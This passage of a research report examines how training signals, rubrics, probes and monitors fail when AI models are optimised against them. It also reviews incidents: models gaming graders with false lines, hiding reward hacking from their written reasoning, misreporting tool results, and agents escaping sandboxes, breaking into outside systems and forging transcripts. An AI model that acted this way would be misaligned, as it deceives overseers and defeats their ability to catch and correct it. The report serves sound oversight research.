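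When score-only judges supplied the reward, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's ratings began to fall, as in the 2022 curve. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not solve the problem. When reasoning judges supplied the reward, the gold judge's ratings became very high.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of answering well. The same answers did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. Shared weaknesses may explain why neither the gold judge nor the benchmark revealed the problem.

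Reasoning doesn't reliably keep a judge accurate when a model is trained against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used language-model judges to penalise reward hacking in a coding task. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first improved accuracy at the end of training for one model and reduced it for another.

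### Rubrics

Training against a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

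Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%. During training, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by each judge since the last checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The judges differed by 9 points in accuracy on ordinary answers, but later by more than 40 points in how often their new credit was wrong.

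Training with a stronger judge did not correct for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who worked without it still preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical consultations. After a model was trained on a rubric that adds up points, its answers scored 5 points higher on coverage but 28 points lower on appropriateness, which fell to less than half its starting level. The same judge gave both scores, so the gap comes from which criteria the reward included.

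*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random subset of criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their rewards were comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer graded the model on separate questions. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

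| Subject and rubric | Best score from the stronger judge | Average over steps 400–600 | Training judge's score on its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medicine, about half dropped each step | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science, about half dropped each step | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

In the medical run with all criteria, the stronger judge's score on separate questions peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same questions kept rising, to 72%. A constant bias in the stronger judge could not cause this fall, but errors that grow as the answers change could.

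Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points when all criteria counted. Stopping the all-criteria run at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5%, well above the later average with criteria dropped. The stronger judge was therefore most useful for showing when to stop training.

### Penalties on written reasoning

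A model trained with a penalty on its written reasoning can reduce that penalty either by misbehaving less or by mentioning its misbehaviour less. If the penalty depends only on the text, both changes receive the same reward. The reasoning can therefore still look like an account of the model's work after it has lost the information that made it worth monitoring. A related problem occurs in natural language autoencoders when training produces private codes, which are readable sentences that no longer have their ordinary meaning.

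In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to read another model's chain of thought and penalise signs of reward hacking. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the results, these penalties can fail to stop the hacking and lead to reasoning that hides it.

Google described an accidental case in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

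A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement while hacking was apparently increasing. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure overstates how much information was lost because it is based on words rather than hacks. Someone reading the reasoning could still have found most of the hacks, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

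In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. But comparing two small runs doesn't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. The size of the effect may also vary between developers, since Cheng notes that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models.

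### Probes that go out of date

A linear probe measures how far an activation points in one fixed direction. Training changes the model's activations, so the information may no longer lie in that direction. If the relevant pattern turns 60 degrees away from it and keeps its length, its contribution to the probe's score falls by half, because cos 60° = 0.5. A new probe could still read the information.

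Wong and colleagues measured this drift in Qwen3-4B. They trained a probe on other data and penalised the model whenever the probe detected reward hacking in the coding task. The probe used a design by Kramár and colleagues that is more flexible than a linear probe. Most runs still ended in hacking. At first, hacks escaped the penalty because of errors the probe already made, and later the model's activations shifted. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the probe on the original and trained models' activations for the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average.

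A probe trained on examples of the same hack did better. The researchers collected these examples from three earlier runs without a monitor. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, no hacking took hold and the probe's scores did not drift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe also suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32. Someone who looked only at the low rate of hacking would miss that the probe was becoming less able to detect a hack.

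The experiment also shows that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works during training. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. With the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for an attempt to hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honest work was rewarded more even though the monitor missed one hack in ten.

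### Defences

Keeping a signal out of training removes the direct pressure on it, but Google's accidental run shows that developers also need to check that their training code excludes it.

Some pressure remains if developers use the signal to choose between models. Picking the best of 20 training runs by a monitor's score is best-of-n selection with n = 20, which gives a divergence of about 2. This pressure is much weaker than that from reinforcement learning, but it adds up over repeated rounds of development.

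Leaving a signal out of training also deprives developers of a way to correct the model. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for oversight, but accepts that supervising reasoning steps might improve safety enough to justify making them less useful to monitors. That would be easier to defend if developers had another reliable way to detect misbehaviour, but the alternatives may be getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

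Developers have to keep scores and rubrics in training, so they need a separate check to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper test that needs no outside judge. They have the model in training write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap usually narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Changes in the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. But the test relies on the same rubric, so it probably can't reveal a missing criterion.

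*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in rubrics before training. Developers can combine this repair with dropout or a separate judge. The paper also notes that developers of scalar reward models often use several at once. This helps only to the extent that the models make different errors, and models trained on the same preferences may share many errors.

Developers can correct a general fall in a probe's scores by changing the threshold. If the probe can no longer separate good cases from bad ones, they have to train a new one on recent activations, which requires new examples with known answers. Using the new probe as a penalty may start the drift again, so developers should keep at least one probe out of training to measure the drift. Wong and colleagues found that frequent or heavy penalties suppressed hacking better but were more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor.

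*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer to test specific claims about the developer's own checks, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect a rogue agent. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced, but neither the proposal nor the announcement shows that the arrangement catches failures.

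### Expressiveness and independent checks

The evidence suggests that the lack of an independent check does more harm than expressiveness. Scalar rewards were easy to over-optimise, even though only flags were less expressive in these experiments. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the real and simulated monitors both gave a final yes/no decision, but the simulated ones held up better because their errors did not depend on anything the model wrote. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the same judge and found the damage by checking criteria the reward had left out.

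Expressive signals have additional weaknesses. A judge that reads text can respond to its wording, and written reasoning can leave out things the model did. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in their survey that rewarding every step of a solution can lead to severe reward hacking, and that rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better. However, they suggest the cause may be a shortage of reliable labels for individual steps, which would also be a problem of checking.

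None of these experiments varied expressiveness while keeping the quality of the check the same, so expressiveness may have a separate effect. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' visual rubrics, where adding a program reduced undeserved credit for deceptive answers without changing the format. That check was only partly independent of the judge, because a language model still had to copy the values out of each answer.

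## Records from real audits, deployed monitors and incident investigations

Oversight tools are also run on models without planted flaws, where developers have no known answer to check the results against. Their audit and incident reports record what first raised suspicion, how people checked it and what they did about it. In most cases, people acted on something they could read directly, such as a log, a script or a training example. Interpretability tools mainly helped them decide where to look and interpret what they found.

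### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The transcripts did not reveal why. During the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a conversation that had switched to Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

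The word "vodka" in the prompt might have given the model that idea. But the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The references to Russian were persistent and began before any plausible cue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, the pair would teach a model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples like this.

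The NLA helped narrow the search, but it's hard to tell by how much. Someone who had read only the transcripts might also have suspected bad data, just as older Claude models often guessed the NLA's explanations in Karvonen and colleagues' test.

The training examples are the strongest evidence in this case, because anyone with access to the data can read them. They show that some of the data was faulty, but not that it caused the switching. Anthropic could test whether it did by retraining the model without those examples. The paper reports neither such a test nor a correction to the data.

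In another case, Opus 4.6 would repeatedly write a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, although its own calculations kept giving 24. The researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with incorrect answers before they used the NLA to investigate. Starting with an explanation makes free text riskier to use, because an NLA writes hundreds of words about each activation, many of them false, and a reader who expects a particular explanation has a good chance of finding something that fits.

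### Misreported tool results

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one example, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The transcript fits at least two explanations. Opus might have relied on its own arithmetic, or it might have set out to hide the tool's result. Developers would worry much more about the second.

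The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that answer afterwards. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

They then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus read the problem, before the tool returned a result. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on both the tool's result and its own earlier answer, but more on its own.

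The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, using a method that can't produce a made-up explanation. It doesn't test the conclusion about deception, which depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning a plan to deceive. That is weak evidence because NLA descriptions often omit information that the activation contains.

A further test could use problems Opus can't solve without the tool. If the account is right, Opus should report the tool's answer, because it has no earlier answer to go back to. Here too, the paper doesn't report any change to the model.

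Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order in general, using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then more resource-intensive methods to test them. Anthropic likewise advises corroborating NLA findings before fully trusting them, and its own figures support that caution. In the audit exercise with a hidden objective, agents that had an NLA but no training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, although agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

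### Reasoning about graders

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model to describe how it was tested, has a section on the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from training. The model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

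The script contains both a macro and a line denying it, which a reader can see without an NLA. The NLA adds a motive, and the false line supports that motive because it is hard to see what else the line was for. The evidence would be much weaker if the model had only used a macro, since it might have forgotten the instruction.

Anthropic took its best-documented action during this model's training because of what the model wrote in ordinary text. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning in February. The model had started to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training tasks and their automatic scoring, then resumed training from a version that hadn't learned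 these habits.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that two later models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, also reason about graders at significant rates and don't always write this reasoning down, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will undercount it. The card also says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The card's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, but the logs show the actions without showing this awareness.

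### Monitors in production

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

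The team used to aim to fully understand how neural networks work. It now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical than explaining every mechanism, and Anthropic already uses production monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

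An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second layer. If a monitor that reads text catches 90% of bad cases and one that reads activations catches 40%, running both catches 94%, provided their misses are independent. A production monitor also has to be cheap to run. In May, Anthropic considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so an activation monitor would probably have to read only selected positions or use a cheaper method.

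Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a deployed monitor that combines most of the output formats. After each of Claude's replies, a short added instruction asks the model to assess the conversation. Claude then fills in a small form:

- whether the user made a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
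- whether Claude refused
- one sentence explaining the assessment

Reviewers use the priority score to decide which conversations to read first and the sentence to know what to look for. The model has already processed the conversation, so producing these outputs takes only a few extra tokens.

At a 1% false-positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. The stronger classifier can also make mistakes, so these figures don't account for misuse that both overlook. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped them improve their other classifiers. This is better evidence of usefulness than agreement with a classifier, although it doesn't show how much the explanation adds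 beyond the score.

### From an alarm to a human decision

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had a chain-of-thought monitor but wasn't running it on this work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in an ordinary week.

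The evaluation organization METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to forge or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones. As Henry points out, METR never mentions activations in its report, and the investigators could no longer query the main model involved. They therefore had little independent evidence to check the agents' written accounts against.

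OpenAI has since introduced tools that, according to Fortune (2026), should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the activity automatically, so it no longer continues when staff are slow to respond.

When Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, without anyone having to read a rationale first, then ends the task and alerts a person.

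Whether a bare flag is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If a flag is right with probability p, acting on it prevents a harm H, and acting wrongly costs C, then acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C.

Suppose that stopping a harmless task wastes $10 and a real escape would cost $1 million. Stopping the task is then worthwhile if the flag has at least a 0.001% chance of being right. If discarding three days of training costs $3 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, it is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 23%. Developers will usually want someone to examine the evidence before making a decision like that.

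Human review can also introduce errors. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A reward hacking flag would be harder to dismiss wrongly if it included a solution that cheats, because the reviewer could submit that solution and see whether it earned the reward.

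An experiment by Anthropic shows why such mistakes matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Wrongly dismissing a few flags would presumably do less damage than training on 80 flawed environments at once.

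Evidence also has to be read to be useful. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The transcripts were clear enough to justify immediate action, but no one had acted on them for about three months. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and wrote that there was no indication Anthropic's systems would ever have caught these cases.

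Anthropic says pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment of this severity either. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

### Evidence that persuades other people

In the Redwood Research essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internal state is unlikely to persuade enough people to take expensive steps, such as withdrawing the model. Some developers hope to use such evidence to detect a dangerous model before it does anything harmful.

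Greenblatt imagines a tool that accurately reports what a model expects to happen. The tool indicates that a proposed action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People examine the action and hear an explanation, but still can't see how it would cause harm. Greenblatt doubts they would respond strongly, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well. The same would apply to a deception probe that gives higher scores when the model is shown a fake opportunity to escape.

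This argument is about persuasion, so internal evidence could be correct and still fail to convince anyone. Its weakest assumption is that people won't trust a signal they can't interpret. Doctors sometimes treat patients who have abnormal brain recordings but no visible symptoms, because those patterns have predicted illness before. People might come to trust a probe in the same way if it had repeatedly predicted misbehaviour they could see. Greenblatt accepts a version of this, saying that internal evidence could be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how long a track record people would demand.

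Testers can also use internal evidence to decide which behaviour to look for. If an NLA suggested that a model would sabotage code whenever it believed nobody was keeping logs, testers could create that situation and record what happened. The recording would persuade people who don't know what an activation is. Internal evidence also guided the search in the wrong-language case, but that search led to training data.

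Greenblatt agrees that this is one of the best uses of internal evidence, but warns that an intensive enough search might make any model look misaligned. If an ordinary model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, trying 50,000 prompts will turn up about five bad examples. Testers should report how many prompts they tried and run the same search on a comparison model.

Internal evidence can also help people interpret behaviour already on record. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic is rerunning its models with targeted changes to the environment and inspecting their internal states to find out whether they knowingly disregarded signs that they had reached the real internet. The office also asked in the letter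 for evidence from outside the transcripts, which suggests that at least some policymakers want such evidence, although only to explain actions that everyone agrees took place.

Some uses don't require persuading the public. A company's staff could restrict a suspicious model's access, or the company could commit in advance to act if a particular measurement crossed a threshold. Greenblatt also acknowledges that if an AI's actions become too complex for people to understand, even with the help of debate, a misaligned system could cause harm without leaving any behavioural evidence that would convince them.

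### Combining the formats

These records suggest using different output formats in stages. Every case gets a flag or score that takes little compute, a person or a language model reads text about the selected cases, and someone runs an independent test before making an expensive change. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review, though it warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

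In the earlier example, a company has a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and its first monitor selects 90 bad transcripts and 9,999 good ones. If a second stage reads text about each selected transcript and keeps 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, 72 bad transcripts and about 500 good ones remain. If a conclusive test takes an hour, the company needs about 570 hours of testing, compared with more than 10,000 if it tested everything the first monitor selected.

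The saving comes with more missed cases. The first stage misses 10 bad transcripts and the second discards another 18, so the two together find 72%. Later stages can remove false alarms, but they can't recover cases an earlier stage missed. If the first monitor covers only 90% of the company's traffic, the share found falls to about 65%.

Free text is therefore also useful before the first stage, for finding problems that no existing score covers. Developers can then turn one laborious discovery into a quick check that they run on everything, much as *AuditBench* built a classifier for the flaw that nobody had planted.

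### Failures nobody noticed

Case reports describe only the failures that somebody found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so reviewers received no alerts and would have seen no difference between a disabled monitor and a year without misuse.

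Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a weak way to measure how many bad ones a monitor misses. If reviewers read 300 and find nothing wrong, about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be bad. In the example above, that would be 9,900 of the 990,000 transcripts that the first monitor did not select. A better way is to insert transcripts of known misbehaviour and count how many raise an alarm. This would also reveal whether somebody had switched the monitor off, but it can't show how well the monitor detects kinds of misbehaviour that the testers didn't think to include.

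Under the proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn, evaluators inside AI companies would also test whether they can trust the monitors, which developers often build from their own internal models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions and having outside evaluators verify it.

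Records of successful audits have a similar gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases in which NLA descriptions led to a useful explanation, but they don't count the leads that wasted an auditor's time. Two successes from three leads would be much more impressive than two from fifty. A log of every lead would let other developers estimate how much checking each useful finding requires.
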